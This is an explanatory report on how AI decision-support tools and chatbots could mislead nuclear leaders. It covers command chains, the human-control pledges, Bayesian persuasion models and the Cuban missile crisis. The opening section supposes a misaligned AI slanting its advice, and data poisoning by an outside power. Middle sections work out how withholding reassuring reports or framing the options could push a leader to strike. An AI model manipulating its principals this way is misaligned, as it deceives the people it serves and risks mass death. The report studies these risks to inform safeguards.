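# AI manipulation of leaders and advisers in nuclear crises

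## How nuclear decisions are made and where an AI adviser enters

AI manipulation of leaders in a nuclear crisis means an AI system steering the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons, or the people who advise them. An AI could do this without launch codes by shaping what the person who holds them believes, for instance that an attack is coming or that waiting is more dangerous than striking. Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military AI, according to Chernavskikh and Palayer's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

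The AI may be a decision-support system, which is software that gathers information, assesses it or proposes options for a human decision-maker. It may also be a large language model ("model"), the type of AI behind current chatbots, which is trained on text to produce language.

Persuasion is any change in someone's beliefs or choices caused by communication, honest or not. Manipulation is persuasion by deception, selective omission or exploiting a weakness instead of by honest reasons. An adviser who warns a president, on good evidence, that a first strike would miss the enemy's submarines is persuading him honestly. If the adviser wants the strike and therefore doesn't mention the submarines, he is manipulating the president, even if everything he says is true. Omission is harder to judge because every summary leaves something out. It is manipulative only when the writer leaves out a fact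 to sway the reader rather than to save space.

Misleading advice from an AI could have any of three sources. The model can make an error, such as inventing a troop movement or dropping a caveat. This is not manipulation in the strict sense, but a leader who acts on the error is no better off than one who was manipulated. An outside power can tamper with the model, or plant false material in the data it uses, so that the advice serves that power. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, could slant its advice to suit those aims.

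### From collection to decision

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes nuclear use as the end point of a long process with many interdependent systems, rather than a single choice by a head of state. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, writes that US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision. To see where an AI could exert influence, it is easier to follow the information on its way to the leader, from collection through analysis, options and advice to the decision.

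The first stage is collecting intelligence. Satellites, radars, intercepted messages and human agents produce far more material than people can examine, so AI software sorts it, and its scores determine which images an analyst opens. One example is Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that has applied computer vision to military imagery since 2017. Shanahan lists it among the applications that look unrelated to nuclear weapons but can still affect judgements about them. Sorting mistakes are hard to catch because nobody at later stages knows what is missing.

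Analysts then turn the material into a threat estimate, a judgement of how likely an adversary is to attack, and with what. A model can summarise the material for them. If an adversary drives its mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons, one summary might report only the movement, while another might add that the same units drove out in the same week last year for an exercise. Both are accurate, but the first will alarm a reader more. Calling an attack "a real possibility" rather than "possible" can have a similar effect and leave even less evidence afterwards.

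Planners prepare the options, and software can rank them. Pranay Vaddi, a former US National Security Council official responsible for arms control, discussed this use in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview. An AI could recommend dropping certain targets because they matter little to the president's political aim, or because other weapons have already destroyed them. Vaddi doubts that any human staff could keep track of a general nuclear war while the president is making decisions minute by minute. But ranking also puts some options at the bottom, and a leader with ten minutes to decide is unlikely to consider an option the software leaves out, such as waiting an hour.

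Advice is the stage at which an AI addresses a particular person. It can answer questions, argue back, reassure, or agree, and unlike a written estimate, it can adjust to the listener. That listener need not be the leader. A deputy who consults a chatbot at night may repeat its framing as his own in a meeting the next morning.

The decision comes next, followed by the transmission of the order. An AI that acted here would be launching weapons itself, which is the danger familiar from films and the one governments have promised to prevent.

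In real organisations the chain is messier than this. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and that a "staggering number" of other networks feed or could feed into them. Text from a chatbot that an office uses for some non-nuclear purpose may enter a broader assessment, which may then enter nuclear planning, sometimes with no label to show where the text came from. The leader may then be unaware that an AI contributed to what he is reading.

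Nuclear and conventional forces also share some hardware. The SIPRI paper cites US early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system, whose missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. So an AI tool that a conventional headquarters uses for conventional purposes can influence a nuclear judgement even if no one has put AI into the nuclear system.

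### Who can give the order

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. No law requires him to consult anyone first, and neither Congress nor the defense secretary can veto the order. The military would try to convene an emergency conference where senior officers would brief him on any attack and his options, but he can cut it short. The officers who receive the order verify that it comes from the president but don't check whether he had good reasons for it.

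Russia's published doctrine, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, also gives the decision to the president. Outside analysts have long described three communication briefcases, one each for the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. It is unclear from public sources whether an order needs more than one of them. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, to send a retaliatory order if an attack killed the leadership.

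The Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body chaired by Xi Jinping, commands China's armed forces, including its nuclear forces. China has not published how the Commission, or Xi alone, would make nuclear decisions.

India has the most formal arrangement of the four. Its government announced in January 2003 that only a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, can authorise nuclear use. A separate Executive Council, led by the national security adviser, gives the Political Council advice and carries out its orders.

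The decision to use nuclear weapons formally rests with one person in the United States and with a committee in India. Someone trying to steer the decision would therefore have to influence more people in India, but the difference is smaller if the ministers have all read the same estimate, because manipulating that one document could influence all of them.

Declared policy also affects which false belief could lead a leader to use nuclear weapons. The SIPRI paper contrasts China, which promises never to use them first, with Russia and the United States, which keep the option of first use against a broad range of threats. A Chinese leader who keeps the promise would have to believe that a nuclear attack had begun, whereas a Russian or American leader could strike first in the belief that one was imminent, which is called pre-emption.

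### Minutes, days and years

How much an AI could affect this chain depends on how much time is available. Launch on warning, or firing one's own missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands, leaves very little. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Detection, checking and briefing use up much of that time, and by common estimates the president has ten minutes or less to decide. The flight is even shorter between neighbours such as India and Pakistan.

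In that window, AI can influence the decision only through what is already in place, such as the software that classified the signal, the wording on the screen and the list of options, because nobody is talking to a chatbot. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues that faster pattern recognition in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. Vaddi makes much the same point about the president. Messmer also warns that operators may have neither the time nor the information to challenge a false alarm. Few nuclear crises have happened, so an AI system has little to learn from, and one that learned from other kinds of crisis may misread the signals of a nuclear one.

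A nuclear crisis can last days or weeks. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 took thirteen days, long enough for President Kennedy and his advisers to read estimates, question them and change their minds. A conversational model has the most opportunity to influence an official at this pace, since the official can return to it with follow-up questions over several evenings. Software may also shorten the time for deliberation. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that decision-support systems on a conventional battlefield could push commanders and politicians towards faster reactions, and that an opaque recommendation can bias a decision-maker towards acting. Officials who would have had a week to debate might then have two days.

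Over years, staffs write threat estimates, draw up war plans and decide how many weapons to buy. Vaddi expects AI to be useful here, because better tracking of a mobile launcher hidden in a forest could spare planners from assigning two or three nuclear weapons to it. Small biases in assessments can also add up over these months or years. This long-term work affects decisions in a crisis, because the options a president sees during a ten-minute warning are ones that planners wrote long before, based on even older estimates.

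### What governments are known to use

There is little public information about AI's use in or around these decisions. For the United States, it consists of official statements and press reports, which are not equally trustworthy.

In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its roughly three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models, at first Google's Gemini. Officials presented it as a tool for research, drafting and analyzing imagery, not for nuclear work. It is still relevant to nuclear decisions because, as Shanahan argues, text from general-purpose tools gets passed on.

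The public knows about the CIA's chatbots from press reports. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the agency had built a tool that lets analysts question simulated versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, and the agency's chief technology officer discussed it with the paper on the record. The tool belongs to the analysis link because how a foreign leader would react to an ultimatum is close to the central question of any crisis estimate. How heavily analysts rely on it is not public.

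General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would stay subordinate to human authority and accountability. Both statements can be true if humans keep the authority to decide but base their decisions on information that AI helped to produce.

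Specialists disagree about how far this has gone, or at least about how to describe it. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures, but he thought indirect integration "all but certain". That seems to conflict with Cotton's testimony, unless decision support counts as outside the formal procedure. McGuire, who worked on the American pledge at the White House, told ChinaTalk that "no AI in NC3" misstates the policy. He thinks AI has to be present throughout the system, above all in early warning, and that only the decision to use a weapon must stay with the president. The two disagree partly over where the nuclear system ends, but neither claims that the material reaching a president will stay free of AI.

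Less is public about other countries. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to speed up military decisions and act faster than their adversaries. This is an outside expert's reading, not a Chinese statement. For Israel, Messmer cites reports that Lavender, a system for identifying targets, had a high error rate and that its operators lacked time to verify its recommendations. Lavender is a conventional, not nuclear, system, but it is the nearest public example of a human formally approving what a machine in effect proposes. It raises the problem of automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output despite available contrary evidence.

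### The human-control pledges and their gap

The promise to keep humans in charge is recent. McGuire recalls suggesting it in mid-2021, after a national commission on AI had recommended limits on the technology in decisions to use nuclear weapons. By McGuire's account, Defense Department staff could not see why anyone would do such a thing. In July 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised, in a joint paper submitted to a United Nations conference, to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The paper does not mention AI. The US Nuclear Posture Review, published that October, contains nearly the same phrase about decisions by the president.

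The 2022 texts are the widest pledges on record, and the word "informing" means they cover at least some analysis and advice. But they require only that a human take part, and an officer who reads out a summary drafted by a model has taken part. The texts set no standard for how much of the underlying evidence that officer must have seen, and nobody has published a definition of "critical".

Later commitments were narrower. Shanahan records that an early draft of the State Department's declaration on responsible military AI contained the same promise about informing and executing, but that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi calls their statement "much simpler" and "less expansive" than the American text, and describes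 it as the same sentence in two governments' accounts of one meeting rather than an agreement. He still counts it as a win because Beijing rarely commits itself to anything on nuclear policy. According to the SIPRI paper, from mid-2025, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they intend to keep such decisions under human control.

The Biden–Xi sentence covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In the example of the launchers that left their garrisons, suppose a president reads the summary that omits last year's exercise, concludes that an attack is hours away and orders a strike. That would not break the pledge, because a human made the decision. McGuire explains that the pledge is about who decides. No state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and crossing that line could lead to outcomes nobody chose, so he argues that a person must be the one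 to cross it. The leaders did not address what that person might have been led to believe.

During Donald Trump's state visit to China in May 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington in September, each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both. The two governments set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement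 in command of the technology. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports his remarks and notes that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This understanding is broader than the Lima sentence because it extends beyond nuclear weapons, but it rests on Bessent's account. VOA found it in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only a general remark by Xi about preventing security risks and ensuring that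 AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

Trump, Xi and Putin also held their first three-way summit that day. They promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no concrete agreement, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February.

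Bessent's wording, like the Lima sentence, is about the launch. A human who approves an operation because a system recommended it still counts as "involved". Liao told VOA he worries that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that concrete scenarios showing how an AI's mistakes could start or escalate a war are still lacking, and that governments should do this work before they suffer terrible consequences.

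## How estimates and framing turn into a decision to strike or wait

Strategists worked out how a mistaken belief could start a nuclear war long before AI was a concern. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could still attack because each expects the other to. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) starts with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect this, so each has a reason to fire first. Two nuclear powers are in the same position if striking first leaves a country better off than being struck first.

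Schelling tried to show that these fears feed on each other until someone attacks, but he could not derive that result, at least for rational players who know the same facts. Suppose each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0, and suffering a surprise attack at −0.5. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally or by accident, both still do best to hold back. If one side's chance rises above 50%, the other has to attack in self-defence, and since both can see this, both attack. As long as both chances stay below 50%, the only danger is the original risk of an irrational or accidental attack.

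Fear compounds if people are nervous, because a frightened householder is more likely to shoot at a burglar by mistake, which frightens the burglar. It can also compound through warning systems when the leaders are calm. A radar crew can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that comes to think an attack is more likely will sensibly tell its crews to react to less evidence. This makes it more likely to attack on a false alarm, which usually gives the other side a reason to react to less evidence too. An AI that exaggerated to one government how hostile the other was could start this process before either leader had decided anything.

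Schelling found a similar gradual effect in committees. If each member would vote to attack at a different level of danger, the chance of a majority for attacking rises with the perceived danger. India's Political Council is closer to this case than an American president is.

### The strike threshold

Suppose a leader who waits loses nothing if no attack comes and 100 if one does. If he strikes first, he loses 60 whatever the enemy intended, because some enemy weapons will survive and hit back. If *p* is the probability of attack, he loses 100*p* on average by waiting and 60 by striking. His average loss is therefore smaller if he strikes when *p* is above 60%, which is his strike threshold.

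Ellsberg (1960) gave the general formula for this threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* and called it the "critical risk". Striking when no attack was coming is worse than waiting by 60, and waiting when an attack was coming is worse than striking by 40 (100 minus 60). The threshold is the loss from a needless strike divided by the sum of the two losses, 60/(60 + 40).

Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, worried mainly that the Soviet threshold might be low. If a surprise attack could destroy most American bombers and missiles on the ground, Soviet leaders would see striking first as far better than striking second. They might then strike in response to the ambiguous signs of attack that any warning system sometimes produces. Submarines and hardened missiles raise the threshold because they survive a first strike. If the other side has enough of them, a leader would prefer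 to wait even if he were certain that an attack was coming.

An adviser who wants a strike can therefore raise the leader's estimate of *p* or lower his threshold. The adviser who doesn't mention the enemy's submarines is lowering the threshold. He tells the president nothing about whether the enemy will attack, but if the president now expects a first strike to lead to a loss of 20 instead of 60, he will strike at any probability above 20%.

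The model's figure of 60 does not show how retaliation would vary with the number of enemy weapons that survive and whether they have already left their silos. If the loss from striking an enemy who has begun to launch is 80, because many of the missiles are gone, the threshold rises to 75%. The model also assumes the leader must strike now or never. In a real crisis, an hour's delay may bring a satellite pass or a phone call that settles the matter, so a leader whose own forces would survive has a reason to wait even at 70%. Some leaders would refuse to kill millions of people on the basis of a probability, so no threshold applies to them. Ellsberg claimed only that his framework was "a machine for asking useful questions". He added that policymakers tend to reject such models as too simple and then use cruder ones they have never written down.

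### Ten true reports

Suppose the leader's prior, his estimate before new evidence, is a 5% chance that the enemy will attack, or odds of 1 to 19. Ten independent reports then arrive, five alarming and five reassuring. An alarming report, such as one that launchers have left their garrison, is twice as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't, so it doubles the odds. A reassuring report, such as one that the enemy's foreign minister is still planning a trip abroad, halves them.

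| Reports the leader sees | Odds of attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Five alarming, one reassuring | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| Only the five alarming | 32 to 19 | 63% |

A hypothetical leader starts out believing there is a 5% chance that an attack is coming. Ten reports are available, all of them true. Five would each double the odds of an attack, and five would each halve them. Reading all ten leaves his estimate at 5%, but reading only the five alarming ones raises it to 63%, which is past his threshold for striking.

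Even one reassuring report would have kept the leader below 60%, so the adviser has to hold back all five. That would be hard for a human adviser whose rivals have read the same cables, but it is easier for software that sorts the material before any adviser sees it. A leader with a threshold of 20% is easier to move, since he would be at 30% even after reading two of the reassuring reports.

The leader could protect himself by asking how many reports there were in total. On the assumptions above, about a third of reports will be alarming even when no attack is coming. Five alarming reports out of fifteen are therefore what he should expect if there is no attack, while five out of five would be strong evidence of one.

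People in experiments only partly make this correction. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had senders who could not lie try to influence receivers by choosing which evidence to show them from a larger pool. They found that this selection was often a bigger source of distortion than simply withholding evidence, and that some receivers partly neglected the fact that what they saw had been selected. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, another laboratory experiment, senders could disclose facts about one attribute or two. With two, they disclosed more unfavourable facts because they expected receivers to be suspicious of any gap, but the receivers were no more suspicious than with one. Neither experiment involved intelligence officers, whose training is partly about this problem, though even a trained officer can only allow for missing reports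 if he suspects that they exist.

The example also assumes that the reports are independent. Suppose instead that three agencies and two chatbots each summarise the same intercepted message. The leader has five alarming documents but only one piece of evidence, so the right estimate is about 10%. If he treats the documents as independent, he arrives at 63% again. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) lists this mistake, correlation neglect, among the ways people depart from correct updating. An adviser can exploit it without hiding anything, by letting the same fact reach the leader several times. This can also happen by accident when offices pass on unlabelled machine summaries.

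### How far a known adviser can move a rational leader

So far the leader has taken the reports at face value. Suppose instead that he knows exactly how the adviser chooses what to show him, and that he updates his beliefs correctly. Economists call persuasion under these conditions Bayesian persuasion, after Bayes' rule for revising beliefs on new evidence.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. By law he must report the full result of his investigation, but he decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question. A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict only the guilty 30%. He gets more convictions with a flawed one that points to guilt for every guilty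 defendant and for three in every seven innocent ones. When the result points to guilt, the judge correctly puts the chance of guilt at 50% and convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

The same method works on the leader with a 5% prior and a 60% threshold. Out of 600 such crises, an attack would really be coming in 30. The adviser's best plan is to raise the alarm in all 30 and in 20 of the other 570. The leader hears 50 alarms and knows that 30 are real, so he puts the probability of attack at exactly 60% each time. At 60% he is indifferent between striking and waiting, and the model assumes that he then does what the adviser wants. He therefore strikes in 50 of the 600 crises, or about 8%.

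No adviser can persuade this leader to strike more often. A rational person's belief after seeing evidence must, on average, equal his belief before seeing it, since otherwise he should have changed his mind already. This leader starts at 5% and strikes only if his belief reaches at least 60%, so he can strike in at most 5/60 of cases, even if his belief falls to zero in all the others. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume an adviser who commits to a method in advance and reports the result truthfully, but they also prove that a manipulator who is free to lie or withhold information cannot gain more than this.

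The leader strikes in at most eight per cent of crises, though 20 of the 50 strikes in the example hit an enemy who was not going to attack. Selective reporting can make a trusting leader strike far more often. Suppose ten reports arrive in every crisis and the adviser passes on only the alarming ones. A leader who takes them at face value will see at least five, enough to prompt a strike, in about a quarter of all crises, and most of those strikes would be unprovoked.

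The protection depends on the leader knowing how the adviser selects information. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) notes that the theory concerns decision-makers who understand how the information is generated and respond to it rationally. A leader with an AI adviser may have no way to learn its selection rule. The system's makers may not know the rule either, and it can change when they update the model. Nuclear crises are also too rare for leaders to learn from experience how often the system raises false alarms.

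The limit also assumes that the leader's prior is correct. Suppose he starts out believing that an attack is 20% likely, but only 5% of such crises lead to one. An adviser who knows this can get him to strike about 21% of the time, with the leader believing that each alarm has a 60% chance of being real. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study the general problem of an adviser and a decision-maker who start from different beliefs. An AI that raised a government's prior over the years would make it easier to get a leader to strike.

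Real people also misjudge how much a piece of evidence is worth. A leader who treats each doubling of the odds as a quadrupling needs three alarming reports, not five, to pass 60%. One who underreacts might read all five and still be below 60%, so not every error in reasoning helps the manipulator. Much persuasion also doesn't rely on evidence. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) notes that economists have mostly modelled the disclosure of evidence, while political advertisers routinely use narratives. A chatbot that mentions Pearl Harbor when a president is worried about a surprise attack gives him no new information about the enemy, but it may make him less willing to wait.

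### When the estimate stays the same and the choice changes

The limit from Bayesian persuasion applies only to beliefs, so it doesn't protect a leader from an adviser who changes how the options look without changing what the leader believes.

Psychologists have described several ways this can happen. The affect heuristic is the habit of judging risks and benefits by the feeling an option provokes. Psychic numbing is the weakening of that feeling as the number of victims grows. Slovic and Lin (2020) point out in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* that people care a great deal about one life at risk but feel almost no difference between 87 and 88 lives, and that concern can even fall as the numbers rise. They cite Ellsberg's account of American war plans, in which expected deaths rose from about 15 million to more than 200 million between 1955 and 1961 because planners had replaced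 atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs, without anyone making a new judgement that so much more killing was necessary. Comparative evaluation means judging an option against whatever is presented beside it. For example, a car's price seems low next to a higher one crossed out on the sticker.

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026) tested these effects on 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024. Participants read a mock news article about a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. They could continue the war or end it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. The researchers varied the number of American troops who would die if the war continued, from 100 to 40,000, and in one version did not mention troop deaths. For half the participants the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and for the other half 2 million.

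Support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8% when the article did not mention troop deaths to 50% when it predicted 40,000. For the larger strike it rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. Even when only 100 American deaths were expected, more than a fifth of participants chose a nuclear strike. Until the expected losses reached 8,000 troops, support differed little between a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and one that would kill 2 million, which fits psychic numbing. A higher forecast of troop deaths is new information that a person could reasonably respond to, so these results are closer to the case of the adviser who changes the leader's estimate of the losses than to pure framing.

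The researchers then showed everyone the three options together: continue the war, kill 100,000 people or kill 2 million. Among those who had first seen only the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40.0%. In this group, 169 participants who had rejected the larger strike chose the smaller one. One called it "kind of like a bargain". Slovic and colleagues interpret this as comparative evaluation, in which the smaller strike becomes acceptable because it is so much better than the larger one. A less troubling explanation for part of the rise is that some participants may have thought 2 million deaths were too many but 100,000 were not. They could switch without being inconsistent because they had not been offered the smaller strike before.

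The other half of the sample had first seen only the smaller strike, and adding the larger one barely changed their overall support for nuclear use, from 31.6% to 32.2%. Comparing the two halves is a cleaner test, because the researchers had divided people at random and both halves now had the same three options and the same facts. In the first half, 40.0% chose a nuclear strike, compared with 32.2% in the second. With nearly 1,500 people in each half, that gap of about eight points is unlikely to be chance, and it came from what they had seen first.

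An August 2025 Scientific American article, *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, described the result as a decoy effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes another one more attractive. The published paper reports no such overall effect from adding the larger bomb. Some participants were drawn to the smaller strike, but others moved up to the larger one, and 36 people turned against bombing altogether when they saw the two death tolls side by side. A manipulator who added an extreme option could therefore get the opposite of what he wanted.

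Leaving an option off the list can also affect the decision. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, told Scientific American about an experiment in which some participants chose among nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others also had an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when the list included that option. Some who would have picked the strike with the fewest deaths apparently wanted no strike but did not think to ask for that option. The article does not report the size of the effect. If the effect holds for presidents, software that leaves waiting off its list would make them more likely to strike.

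### From survey respondents to presidents

The participants in the Iran survey were paid volunteers answering questions online, with no staff and no responsibility for what followed. In the scenario, the United States faced no threat of nuclear retaliation, and Iran was not about to launch anything, so the choice was not about pre-emption. The percentages therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a president is to use nuclear weapons. Public support also varied between surveys. In an earlier survey with a similar scenario and 20,000 troops at risk, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that about 56% would approve the smaller strike and 48% the larger one. Support was lower in the new survey, even with 40,000 troops at risk.

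American leaders did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, despite heavy losses. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, fear of a wider war with the Soviet Union and China, and concern about America's reputation. The survey could reproduce little of this, which is another reason for caution about its results. The researchers worry that memory of the bombings is fading. They may be right, but their data come from a single period and cannot show a trend.

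The argument for applying the results to presidents is that the psychological mechanisms are general, even if the percentages are not. Daniel Post, one of the researchers and a former nuclear strike adviser at US Strategic Command, told Scientific American that "there's a mind involved in this". Experience may weaken these effects, but a president has probably never made a nuclear decision before and would have minutes to make this one. Real nuclear options also tend to come as a menu of larger and smaller strikes, like the one the experiment tested. Slovic and colleagues conclude that advisers could manipulate a leader, "consciously or not", by choosing which options to present. The survey makes this plausible, but only an experiment on senior officials could show how large the effect would be.

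A president is also one person, and people can differ widely from these averages. The researchers asked about eight attitudes that they associate with a desire to punish, such as support for the death penalty. People who held five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. People who later rated the comparison between the bombs as important supported the smaller strike by about 46 points more than those who did not, though some may have given that reason to justify a choice they had already made. A human adviser who has known a president for years may have a good idea of which comparisons persuade him, and an AI that has talked with him many times might learn the same thing.

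## How leaders were misled, or resisted bad advice, in past crises

People who answer a survey know that nobody will die because of their answer. Evidence about leaders whose decisions could kill people comes from past crises. It is richest for the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, because President Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings and the US government has since declassified much of what its officials wrote to one another.

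### The estimate of September 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union shipped large amounts of weaponry to Cuba. On 19 September the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of its purpose, published in part as the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, and that it knew an offensive base might provoke the invasion it hoped to deter. The analysts wrote that medium-range nuclear missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but they thought a submarine base more likely, and considered both incompatible with Soviet practice and "with Soviet policy as we presently estimate it". *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, a CIA cable sent the day before, summarizes the reasoning. Missiles were unlikely unless Soviet policy had changed radically, because they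 risked American intervention, and nothing indicated such a change.

The first missiles had already reached Cuba. The analysts were judging how likely missiles were from their view of Soviet policy, so only strong evidence would have made them doubt that view, and they were getting little evidence. When Kennedy asked about this on 20 October, Ray Cline of the CIA told him that no U-2 spy plane had photographed Cuba between 29 August and 14 October. The National Security Council's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (1962) record his reasons as bad weather and a wish not to activate the new Soviet air-defence missiles.

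Refugees and agents did report missiles during those weeks, but CIA rules held their reports back. Lehman (1962) described two of these rules in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, a review for the agency's director. One required the agency's photo interpreters to corroborate such reports, and a later one banned publication. Analysts therefore needed photographs to publish a report of missiles, and by Cline's account there were none for six weeks. According to another CIA post-mortem, now held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the ban prolonged scepticism "until the eleventh hour". Without it, according to the same post-mortem, a notice of possible missiles could have appeared in late September if the offices involved had agreed on a text. The CIA's director, John McCone, had suspected since August that the air-defence missiles were there to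 protect nuclear ones. He underlined the post-mortem's statement that no valid reports of an offensive build-up existed when the agencies discussed the estimate, and put a question mark in the margin.

Nobody was trying to deceive Kennedy, but a rule meant to keep rumours out of print also kept out true reports, and people who read only the finished product could not tell that anything was missing. Software that discards reports below a certain score could make the same mistake, with no official there to question it.

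### Kennedy and the advice to strike

A U-2 photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy was told on the morning of the 16th. At first he thought the United States would certainly have to take out the missiles. That morning's meeting ended with the Pentagon assigned to study a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion, while the State Department looked for ways to act without surprising America's allies, according to the tape transcripts that Naftali and Zelikow edited in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. By evening the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had agreed that an attack should hit every significant military target in Cuba, not just the missiles, according to a note in the JFK Library's copy of the transcripts. Some civilians also favoured an air strike, including Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, and McGeorge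 Bundy, the national security adviser.

They had a real reason to hurry. According to an intelligence report from that October, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, at least sixteen missiles could be fired within 18 hours of a decision to launch, and the number was expected to reach 32 within a week. But this also made a botched strike more dangerous, because any missile the bombers missed might soon be ready to fire.

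Kennedy met the Chiefs for 45 minutes on 19 October. General Curtis LeMay, who led the Air Force, told him that a naval blockade would "lead right into war" and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich", according to the transcript in W. W. Norton's *Meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2001). The Munich remark was a narrative that contained no information about Khrushchev or the missiles. It was also personal, because Kennedy's father had supported appeasement as ambassador in London. LeMay probably believed what he said, and he said it in front of colleagues who could object. But if he chose the remark because it would hurt Kennedy, it comes close to what this report calls manipulation.

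During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy asked General Curtis LeMay how the Soviets would respond to an attack on Cuba. LeMay answered that they would do nothing, provided Kennedy told Khrushchev again that the United States would fight over Berlin, according to History News Network's account of the meeting. In Ellsberg's formula, the worse the consequences of a strike, the greater the danger from waiting must be to justify one. LeMay's prediction implied that a strike would have almost no bad consequences, which would make it look right even if the danger from waiting were small. Kennedy did not accept the prediction. *JFK vs. Curtis LeMay* quotes him telling the Chiefs that the point of the blockade was "to avoid, if we can, nuclear war".

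Kennedy still kept the option of an air strike open. On Saturday 20 October, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the other Chiefs that the president might want to attack as early as the next morning, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*. The notes for 21 October show that on Sunday Taylor took General Walter Sweeney, whose aircraft would carry out the raid, to see Kennedy. According to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's notes of that meeting, Sweeney said he was confident of success but that the raid would probably not destroy all the known missiles. Kennedy confirmed the blockade and announced it on Monday evening.

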